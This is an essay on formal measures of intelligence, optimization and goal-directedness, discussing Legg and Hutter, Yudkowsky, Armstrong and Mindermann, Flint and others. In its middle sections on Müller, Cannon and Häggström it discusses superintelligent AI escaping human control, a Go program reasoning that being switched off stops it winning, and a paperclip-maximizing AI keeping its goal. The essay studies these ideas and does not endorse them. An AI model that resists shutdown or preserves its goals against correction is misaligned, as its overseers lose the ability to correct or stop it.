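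Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards, which makes the symmetry exact. They define an agent's dual as the agent that acts as the original would if it saw every reward with its sign reversed. If the measure gives equal weight to environments that differ only in the sign of their rewards, the dual's score is the negative of the original's. In the warehouse, deducting 0.1 for each delivery to the wrong bay gives the adapting robot a total of 1.8 and the reward-avoiding robot −1.8. The always-north robot gets zero, as does any agent that ignores rewards.

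A score of zero doesn't always mean that an agent ignores rewards, though. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes agents that seek extreme total rewards, whether positive or negative, and these also score zero on a symmetric measure. For example, a robot could toss a coin before each set of deliveries to decide whether to seek or avoid rewards. It would respond to rewards in every set and still average zero.

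Alexander and Hutter think a negative score makes sense for an agent that extracts punishments, if intelligence means average performance. They also consider using the absolute value of the score, which would rate an agent and its dual as equally intelligent. That seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", since both agents use the same ingenuity. It also makes clear that the sign of the score depends on whether the agent's goal agrees with the examiner's.

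### The choice of reference machine

The examiner also decides how much each environment counts when choosing the "reference machine", the idealized computer that runs the programs. K depends on this machine because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher.

Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be with an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001. This weighting lets them bring AIXI's score close to zero, and a similar construction lets them bring an agent that does nothing close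 to the top. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had similarly shown that, with the right reference machine, an agent's performance in any one chosen environment can determine its score almost exactly.

In the warehouse, too, if the environment that rewards going south has 99.9 per cent of the weight, a robot that always goes south scores 0.999 and the adapting robot scores about 0.900. So unless the weights are spread over many different goals, a high score is not evidence that a system can serve whatever goal it is given.

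Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) takes a similar view of very powerful agents such as AIXI, provided they can practise before the test, but adds that the choice matters for more limited agents, the only kind anyone can build. Even with an ordinary machine, simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

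Alexander and Hutter suggest that the measure's dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage. An examiner who wants to measure chess intelligence, for example, could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are easiest to program. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it abandons the aim of a single neutral scale and gives the examiner a second way to choose the goals.

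### Wolpert's measure

David Wolpert, of NASA's Ames Research Center, had worked on an earlier measure that compares a player's action with the available alternatives. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines a player's "intelligence" as the share of possible actions that would have done no better than the actual one, according to a chosen utility function and with the other players' actions held fixed. A score of 1 means that the player made the best available move. If every player scores 1, none of them could gain by changing only their own move, so the game is in a Nash equilibrium.

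Wolpert's calculation resembles Yudkowsky's. If a player can choose where the eight-sector wheel stops, and higher numbers are better, choosing 7 scores 7/8 on Wolpert's measure, because seven of the eight options are no better than 7. The same choice is worth 2 bits of optimization power. Choosing 8 scores 1 and is worth 3 bits. On a wheel with a million sectors, the best choice would still score 1 but be worth about 20 bits, so Wolpert's measure doesn't reward a player for having more options. But it captures difficulty no better than optimization power does, since a perfect move in noughts and crosses gets the same score as a perfect move in Go.

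Wolpert's measure, like Yudkowsky's, needs only a preference ordering and a way to weight the alternatives. But it compares a player's choice only with the other choices that player could have made, which partly solves the problem of wealth. A rich investor and a poor one both score 1 if each makes the best choice available to them.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* also distinguishes between two kinds of utility function. A "private" utility is part of the player's own program, which tries to increase it, while a "personal" utility is one that an analyst assigns from outside. This distinction is very nearly the one between a held ordering and an attributed one. The measure works with either kind, and a player can score higher on a utility it isn't pursuing than on the one it is. By design, the definition does not separate skill from "dumb luck".

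In practice the designers can set the private utilities too. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of twenty items a learning program that chose a bin for it. The aim was to use as few bins as possible. When every program's utility was the result for the whole group, the items occupied an average of 7.84 bins after 200 steps. When each program's utility was roughly the difference its own item made to that result, the average fell to 3.32. Because the group did better when the programs pursued a different goal from the group's, an observer who inferred each program's goal from the group's success could easily have got it wrong.

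### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The difference between serving a goal and having one also matters to Müller and Cannon's objection about the two senses of "intelligence". They reconstruct the case for existential risk from AI from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake).

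Müller and Cannon distinguish general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, from instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They accept the premise about control for general intelligence and the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the instrumental kind. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

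They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to question whether it was worth doing, and a superintelligent machine should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would escape human control if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The game-playing program AlphaZero is already superhuman, but it poses no such threat because it knows nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, a chess machine would have to think beyond the game and realize, for instance, that it could win by killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working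 out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that can rethink its problem in this way should also be able to question its goal. They find it arbitrary to assume, as defenders of the risk argument do, that a superintelligent Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

The example of the general doesn't support their conclusion. A general who gives up a battle to win the war changes plans in pursuit of the same goal. Legg and Hutter's measure already requires this kind of flexibility, which is why Deep Blue scores so low, but it never requires an agent to ask whether reward is worth having. An agent could move between very different problems and still be instrumental.

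### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. But it would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return.

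Häggström also answers the complaint about which thoughts the Go program can have. A thought may be accessible in the sense that the program can consider it, or in the stronger sense that the program can conclude it is true. A superintelligent program could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. But if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping the promise is better is false, and the program would reject it for that reason, just as an intelligent person rejects the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

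This works only if "better" is relative to the program's own goal. Häggström accepts that his reasoning would mostly fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Müller and Cannon had fairly complained that defenders of the risk argument rarely state or justify their assumptions about ethics, but Häggström has the stronger argument on this point. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence *can* go with almost any goal. People sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that intelligence allows such revision, not that it requires it.

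However, he begins with a machine that already has a final goal. His explanation of why it would keep that goal requires the machine to judge the proposed change by the paperclip ranking, so the machine must hold that ordering, not merely have it attributed to it. Instrumental intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it doesn't guarantee this. When the examiner moves the reward from the north bay to the south bay, the robot adapts and doesn't try to keep its old destination. The orthogonality thesis doesn't guarantee it either, since it concerns which goals an intelligent system could have, not whether a particular system has one. Häggström's version of the risk argument therefore needs a further premise, that the machine will have a lasting goal of its own. Without that premise, highly capable instrumental AI could still be seriously dangerous if people design or use it badly, as Müller and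 Cannon accept.

Häggström comes close to supplying the missing premise by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't work out that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer treats any apparent change of goal as evidence of a more complicated goal that was there all along, so no behaviour could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström concedes that the answer involves "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

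## When crediting a system with preferences explains anything

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors is one case of a general problem that Robin Hanson raised in 2008, in the first comment under *Optimization*. Hanson wrote that unless something limits which preferences we may suppose, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. He added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

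A preference ordering can fit any outcome by ranking that outcome first. A coin that lands tails can be credited with a preference for tails, a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a valley with a preference for being there, and a chess engine that blunders away its queen with a preference for losing it. One ordering can cover everything a system does. It ranks the system's actual history first and ties every other history for second, so the system optimizes it perfectly. An ordering that ranks everything equally works too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is a classic result in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, where a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does.

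Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists the trick among its difficult cases. The group doesn't think it seriously threatens the idea of optimization, but expects a good definition to explain why not. That explanation matters because, if any preference ordering counts, saying that future AI will have preferences is no more informative than saying that a coin has them.

### Paying for the ordering

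Yudkowsky's answer uses a version of Occam's razor called Minimum Message Length. Suppose one person has to tell another what a system did in as few bits as possible. The sender can list the events, or state a pattern and then list only what the pattern leaves open. A pattern is worth stating if it makes the whole message, including the pattern, shorter. Crediting a system with preferences therefore explains something only if the message gets shorter when the sender states those preferences and how good the system is at satisfying them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky added a second condition, that there is no better description that doesn't mention optimization.

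His first example is a coin that someone flips 30 times, producing a random-looking string of heads and tails. There are about a billion possible strings (2³⁰), so naming one takes 30 bits. Anyone who says that the coin wanted this particular string needs those 30 bits to name it, plus a few more to say that the coin gets what it wants. The flips then need no further description, but the message is slightly longer than a plain list of them and doesn't help predict the next flip.

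Under an ordering that ranks this string first, the optimization-power formula gives the coin 30 bits, the highest possible score. The description-length test in effect deducts the 30 bits needed to specify the ordering. The same deduction applies to the eight-sector wheel. Someone who sees the wheel stop at 3 and then ranks 3 first gives the wheel a score of 3 bits, but naming one of eight sectors also takes 3 bits.

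If the coin lands heads 30 times in a row, "the coin always wants to come up heads" saves bits by replacing a 30-bit list with a few words. But it fails the second condition, because "the coin always comes up heads" is shorter and predicts exactly as much.

Crediting a chess engine with a preference for winning, by contrast, can shorten a report of its results. Suppose a strong engine plays a hundred games against club players, and someone reports the results to a receiver who knows the rules of chess but nothing about the engine. If a win, a draw and a loss seem equally likely, each result takes about 1.6 bits to report, and all hundred take about 158. The sender might instead use 20 bits to say that the engine plays to win and nearly always does. If it wins every game, hardly anything remains to report. If it draws five, identifying those games takes about 26 more bits, which keeps the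 total under 50.

The same 20 bits are much less useful for predicting the engine's moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each move takes about 5 bits to report, and the engine's side of a forty-move game takes about 200. Knowing that the engine plays to win rules out blunders but leaves most other moves open. Yudkowsky made this point about Deep Blue, noting that predicting it will win is much easier than predicting the final position or the moves that lead to it. In billiards, by contrast, people normally can't predict where the balls will stop without following every collision.

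Crediting a system with a goal helps most when its results are easier to predict than its methods. For example, if an opponent plays a strange opening against a strong chess program, nearly every move that follows will change, but the program will probably still win.

Usually the observer doesn't know the goal beforehand and has to use some of the evidence to find it. In Yudkowsky's accounting, some of the evidence goes to establishing that there is an optimizer at all, some to estimating its target, and some to estimating its power. The hypothesis then has to explain the remaining evidence well, or better still predict it in advance, by enough to outweigh the evidence already used. Yudkowsky calls this "an epistemic profit". An observer might use the first ten of a hundred chess games to work out that the engine plays for wins and not for quick draws, and another ten to judge its strength.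 The hypothesis would then have to explain or predict the other eighty well enough to make up for the twenty already used.

Yudkowsky gave Hanson a similar reply. An observer should believe a system has preferences when that belief helps the observer predict outcomes beforehand, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. An ordering chosen after the event can't do this. He thought that to get started, an observer need only assume that preferences tend to last longer than the gaps between observations. It also helps that things of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences.

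Another commenter thought that people start with far more than this. We have elaborate ideas about what intelligent beings should prefer, based on our own preferences, and anyone who speculates about alien or artificial minds needs to justify using those ideas.

Yudkowsky thought an observer could detect optimization without knowing its final purpose. He imagined finding alien machinery in space whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. They would carry electricity extremely well, whatever the aliens used it for. The observer still needs a preference ordering, but only a limited one in which wasting less power is better. The cables are evidence about whoever made them, and give no reason to think the cables themselves have preferences.

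### Passing the test for one observer and not another

Yudkowsky called his second condition "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". It depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. He accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to credit humans with preferences, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine.

Suppose the chess engine's program is 100,000 bits long and the receiver has a computer to run it on. The engine's moves in one game take only 200 bits to list, so sending the program to report that game would make no sense. But the moves in a thousand games take about 200,000 bits, and the program, which reproduces all of them given the opponents' moves, is now the shorter message. At that point "it plays for wins" no longer adds anything, even though the engine hasn't changed since its first game. The program that makes talk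 of goals unnecessary also contains instructions for scoring a win above a draw, so the held ordering is in the description that doesn't mention a goal.

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure allowed an observer to attribute a preference ordering to a system, provided that the ordering helped predict what the system would do. This test doesn't detect whether the system itself holds the ordering, and Yudkowsky didn't say that it did.

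In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan worried that a programmer might train an AI system that does its own optimizing internally, towards a target nobody intended. He wanted a way to detect this from the source code before anyone ran the system. A definition that applies only when nobody can usefully predict a system mechanically doesn't help someone who has the code and can compute what it will do.

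One of his commenters took the opposite view, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand the mechanism. The commenter's example was the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which are born, travel, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but we know how they work and nobody minds turning off the stove. Someone replied that a search algorithm still looks like an optimization algorithm to a person who understands it down to the physical level and can build it at will. The reply seems right, because learning how the chess engine scores positions explains how it pursues wins and doesn't show that it never pursued them.

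### Goals and mistakes

Even an observer who can predict a system perfectly may not be able to tell what it is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assumed an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given the reward function.

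Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that always produces that behaviour, whatever the reward function is.

That planner is a cheat, and a preference for simple explanations might seem to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't. They measured simplicity as Legg and Hutter did, by the length of the shortest program that generates a thing. Consider two accounts of a chess engine:

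- It wants to win, and always chooses the move that it rates best for that purpose.
- It wants to lose, and always chooses the move that it rates worst for that purpose.

The two accounts give the same move in every position. They differ only in two signs, one in the goal and one in the planner. Flipping both takes very few bits, so simplicity hardly distinguishes the engine's supposed goal from its opposite. The same reversal works for any planner and any reward function.

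Two other degenerate accounts are about as simple as any account can be. In one, the engine has no goal and just follows a rule that lists its move in every position. In the other, its only goal is to make exactly the moves it does make, which it achieves perfectly. The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward function generates the engine's behaviour, so describing the behaviour takes at most a few more bits than describing the pair. A short program can then turn the behaviour into either degenerate account, so each account is also within a few bits of the simplest pair.

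The proof requires a programming language in which these steps are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Choosing the very shortest program would still give an answer, but if that program is shorter by only a few bits, a different one could be shortest in another reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to quantify every human bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from errors despite several thousand years of trying.

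This part of the case is weaker. It shows that a sensible account would be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it might still be a mind with goals that makes mistakes. A similar argument would count against using Occam's razor in physics. One could suppose that the universe began as a blank, with a single law that everything happens exactly as it did, and this "law" need be only slightly longer than the best real theory. Physicists still find the razor useful. But the two-sign reversal doesn't rely on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that behaviour and simplicity don't determine which way a preference ordering runs.

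The error could be serious if a machine had to serve the goals it inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to point out that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. The behaviour from which the machine inferred the goals cannot rule out that reward function.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent whose entire algorithm is known to the observer. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The algorithm fits three different accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch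 may change what it enjoys.

A commenter objected that ordinary evidence rules out silly answers. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he thought we could discard any account on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that rejecting particular goals is easy, but there are so many that giving enough examples to leave only the right one would amount to writing the person's goals by hand. The sandwich is also evidence against a wish to be stabbed only if we assume that the man isn't perfectly bad at getting what he wants.

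People make that sort of assumption all the time, and mostly agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and conclude that humans must share some that they didn't learn from observation. Yudkowsky's test for what a system wants and how powerful it is also relies on one. He measures power by success, so an engine that keeps winning must want to win. This rules out the explanation that the engine wants to lose and always fails. It helps less with smaller departures from wanting to win. If the engine draws five games it was winning, the draws could be mistakes or reflect a slight preference for draws, and either explanation may fit the results equally well.

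In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong went further and wrote that "agent has preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. This interpretation feels natural because evolution gave us similar machinery for understanding each other. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI with access to every video feed could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and it "would not be wrong."

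A reader called Veedrac replied by comparing preferences to temperature. People can number temperatures however they like, even giving hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, Veedrac claimed a real preference for a happy life over one of agony, and said that anyone who denies it is mistaken about the world. Armstrong answered that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which is enough for his purposes, but that a generic outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of them.

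The theorem doesn't decide this, because it concerns only behaviour, not what produces it. Two chess programs could make identical moves even though one scores positions and the other looks up each move in a table. Someone who inspects their code can tell which is which, and only the first contains anything like a ranking of positions. Armstrong's button-pressing agent is hard to interpret largely because its algorithm contains no ranking. Inspecting the code still leaves some choices of interpretation. If a program gives wins the lowest numbers and then picks the move with the lowest number, engineers will say that it minimizes a cost function, which assumes that the step that picks the move works as intended. Inferring a goal from behaviour alone requires much larger assumptions.

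### Reading the target off the physics

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that, despite disturbances, reaches a small set of states from a wide range of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction. This definition requires no claims about what anything wants.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. Someone can interrupt it and overwrite the current guess with another number, and the program will still arrive at the right answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed its data like this. A building site behaves like the square-root program. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back, and the house still ends up matching the plans.

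A ball in a valley also qualifies, for the same reason as the marble in a bowl. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push puts it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A random-looking string of coin flips doesn't qualify either, because another 30 flips will almost certainly give a different string.

Yudkowsky's and Flint's tests give different results for the ball. "It wants to reach the bottom" predicts where the ball will stop, but so does "it rolls downhill", so the ball fails Yudkowsky's second condition. Flint counts it as a weak case of optimization. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system handle more disturbances, because the robot will lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. It also makes the system fragile in new ways, since a single wrong bit in the robot's memory might disable it. Flint treats the difference between the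 ball and the robot as one of degree.

They differ most clearly in what he calls retargetability. If a robot moves a vase to a particular spot, changing a few cells of its memory can give it a different destination, and it will then deal with obstacles on the new route as well as it did on the old one. No microscopic change to the ball will make it roll somewhere else; someone would have to reshape the valley. A tree is in between. It grows towards its full size even after someone saws it off at the base, but changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

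Retargetability is better evidence that a system holds a preference ordering than good results or a short description of its behaviour. If changing certain memory cells changes where a robot puts a vase but leaves its skill intact, then those cells encode the destination and help to cause the behaviour. An observer can check this by experiment. This doesn't show that the destination is the robot's own in any deeper sense, because whoever can write to the memory chooses it. A robot that accepts any destination also shows no sign of attachment to its current one.

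Flint also does not make optimization part of intelligence. Following the researcher Eric Drexler, he counts a program that recognizes faces in a single pass as intelligent but not as an optimizing system. On this account, calling a capable AI intelligent does not settle whether it also steers towards a target, which depends on its dynamics.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's bottle cap example, which he owed largely to the researcher Abram Demski, predates Flint's essay and targets an older family of definitions. Under these definitions, a system optimizes for something to the extent that it does better than it would if the system were missing or did something random. A cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap or a cap with a hole in it, so it counts as optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thought the cap was just a rigid object, designed by an optimizer that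 wanted the water to stay put.

He admitted that the example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose second condition excludes the cap because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply. So he used his liver as a second example. It is complicated and hard to describe, and he would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

Filan later found cases of the opposite error, in which a definition fails to count a system that is optimizing. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Suppose one robot carries a vase across a room while a second stands ready to do so if the first fails. The vase would have arrived without the first robot, so comparing the outcome with that robot's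 absence gives it no credit. Yudkowsky's formula would give the first robot zero bits if the baseline included the second, even though the first carried the vase by itself.

Under Flint's definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because the target is no smaller than the basin of attraction. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, but if someone moves a water molecule outside, nothing brings it back. A commenter on Filan's post had already suggested something similar by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms. It would keep the bottle closed against almost anything people tried, while an ordinary cap does so in far fewer circumstances.

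Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimizer. The person, the liver and the economy together form a system that tends towards a larger bank balance, but no part of it has to be "the optimizer", just as neither the planet nor the star has to be the one doing the orbiting. This is sensible for livers, but it wouldn't help a programmer who wanted to know whether a particular piece of software has a target. Flint can answer that only when the system divides fairly cleanly into something that acts and something that it acts on, as with the robot and the vase.

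### Choosing what counts as a state

Under Flint's definition, an observer still has to decide how to describe the system, as the billiard table shows. Flint says that the table isn't an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all finish, and that it has no robust dimensions. That is true of the balls' positions, but not of their speeds. Friction brings every ball to a halt, no matter how hard someone strikes the balls or how often someone nudges them. If a state includes speeds, "all balls at rest" is a small target that the table reaches from a wide range of starts, despite disturbance.

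Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of disorder from the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The result is an improvement only because people care about the switch and not the photon. He wrote that the second law would make optimization impossible if our preferences didn't divide the world into things that matter and things that don't.

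The ball in the valley needs the same division. As it settles, its energy goes into tiny vibrations of the ground. Under the exact equations of classical mechanics, two different states of a closed system never become the same state, so balls that start in different places leave different vibrations behind. The outcomes converge only for an observer who tracks the ball and ignores the vibrations. Flint accepts that a system may move towards its target along some dimensions but not others, and the observer decides which dimensions to look at.

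The observer must also decide what makes a target small. The universe tends towards disorder, but Flint counts it as at most an extremely weak optimizing system because nearly all of its possible states are already disordered. This judgment requires a way of counting states, which serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's baseline. The observer has to set a time limit too, or at least assume a steady supply of power, since every optimizing system eventually runs down.

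These choices leave much less freedom than Hanson's trick does. Once people agree on what to track, how to count states and how long to wait, anyone can disturb the system and see where it ends up. But having a target doesn't make a system interesting. Dovetail accepts that anything that settles into a stable state is a boring kind of optimizer, and is interested only in agents. A reviewer of Flint's essay complained that it leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore that, the reviewer wrote, "optimization risks" will include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from dangerous AI.

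Abel and colleagues argue that no definition of agency can avoid such choices. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to draw a boundary around it, choose the variables that show whether it causes its own actions, pick a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones, and decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these four choices together a reference frame. To illustrate the choice of boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's observation that a person's stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

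*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. The term "reference frame" suggests a reply, since a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Dependence on a frame is harmless if people state the frame and have good reasons for choosing it. But for agency, Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. The one candidate they discuss is predictive usefulness, which leads back to Dennett and to Yudkowsky's test.

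In a later review of his post about the bottle cap, Filan wrote that he regards agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", and that an ideal definition would let people tell whether a controller is an optimizer by inspecting it. As far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

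## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Filan hoped to recognise optimizers by inspecting their workings. Other researchers have instead tried to measure how much Dennett's intentional stance helps to predict a system's behaviour.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" follows a rule that maps its inputs to outputs. An "agent" tries to get as much of something as it can, but occasionally makes mistakes. Any system can be described either way, so the question is which description fits better.

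Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path, which Newton's laws predict. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room close to the set temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that can pick strong moves just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

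The observer uses Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of the system, as a device and as an agent, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The device description covers all the rules a device might follow, and the agent description covers all the goals an agent might have. The observer calculates the probability of the system's actual moves under each of these rules and goals, then takes a weighted average for each description. If the average is nine times as high for the agent description, the probability that the system is an agent is 90 per cent.

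Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device chooses each move using only its last move and what is in the cell ahead. There are about 280 trillion different rules it could follow. An agent heads for one of the four balloons.

When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds were more than ten million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds for an agent rose to almost 100,000 to one. The route was inefficient, but this was outweighed by how hard the blue balloon was to reach.

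These odds depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. In one run the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. The odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device if the observer assumes that agents never change goals, but hundreds of trillions to one that it was an agent if the observer allows them to change goals occasionally.

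The observer also has to choose one of the two descriptions even when both are bad. For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. But assuming that all four directions were equally likely would have given the actual moves about twenty times the probability that the device description gave them.

The experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves in the simulator, so odds of 940 to one are not evidence that anything inside the triangle ranked the balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

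"Agents and Devices" also considers a more general version, in which a device can be any computer program. A program can contain a goal and a method of planning for it, so a device description never needs to be much longer than an agent description. The paper suggests penalising devices for computing time to prevent this. But the planning in an agent description is not penalised, so everything might then look like an agent, and the paper proposes a heavier penalty for complicated goals to compensate. A borderline case like the thermostat could be classed as an agent or a device depending on these penalties.

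### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their main example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be to its left or to its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is and makes one move.

The calculation has three steps:

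1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.)
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing does.

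The second step is needed because the goal alone doesn't determine how competent the mouse is. Using the most random policy at each level of success avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond that level. For a single move, the probability of each action under these policies is proportional to e^(β × utility), where β measures how strongly utility influences the choice. The mouse moves at random when β is zero and becomes almost certain to go for the cheese as β grows.

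Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It is then four times as likely to approach the cheese as to move away, and the policy that matches this has e^(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. To see how well the policy predicts, take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing averages ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is 0 and it scores 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, and 0.69 equals one bit.

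Another mouse always turns left and gets the cheese half the time. Assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour, because any policy that favours the cheese predicts its turn well when the cheese is on the left and badly when it is on the right. But a utility function that rewards ending up on the left predicts this mouse perfectly.

| Mouse | Score for "get cheese" | Score for "end up left" |
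|---|---|---|
| Always goes for the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes for it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |

The always-north robot scored no better than a random one on Legg and Hutter's measure because it ignored the reward. MEG can detect a constant goal like this robot's, but only if someone tests the right utility function.

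The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options. A mouse that made ten such choices perfectly would score 6.9, though it might want cheese no more than a mouse that made one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed rather than random.

### Opposite goals and invented goals

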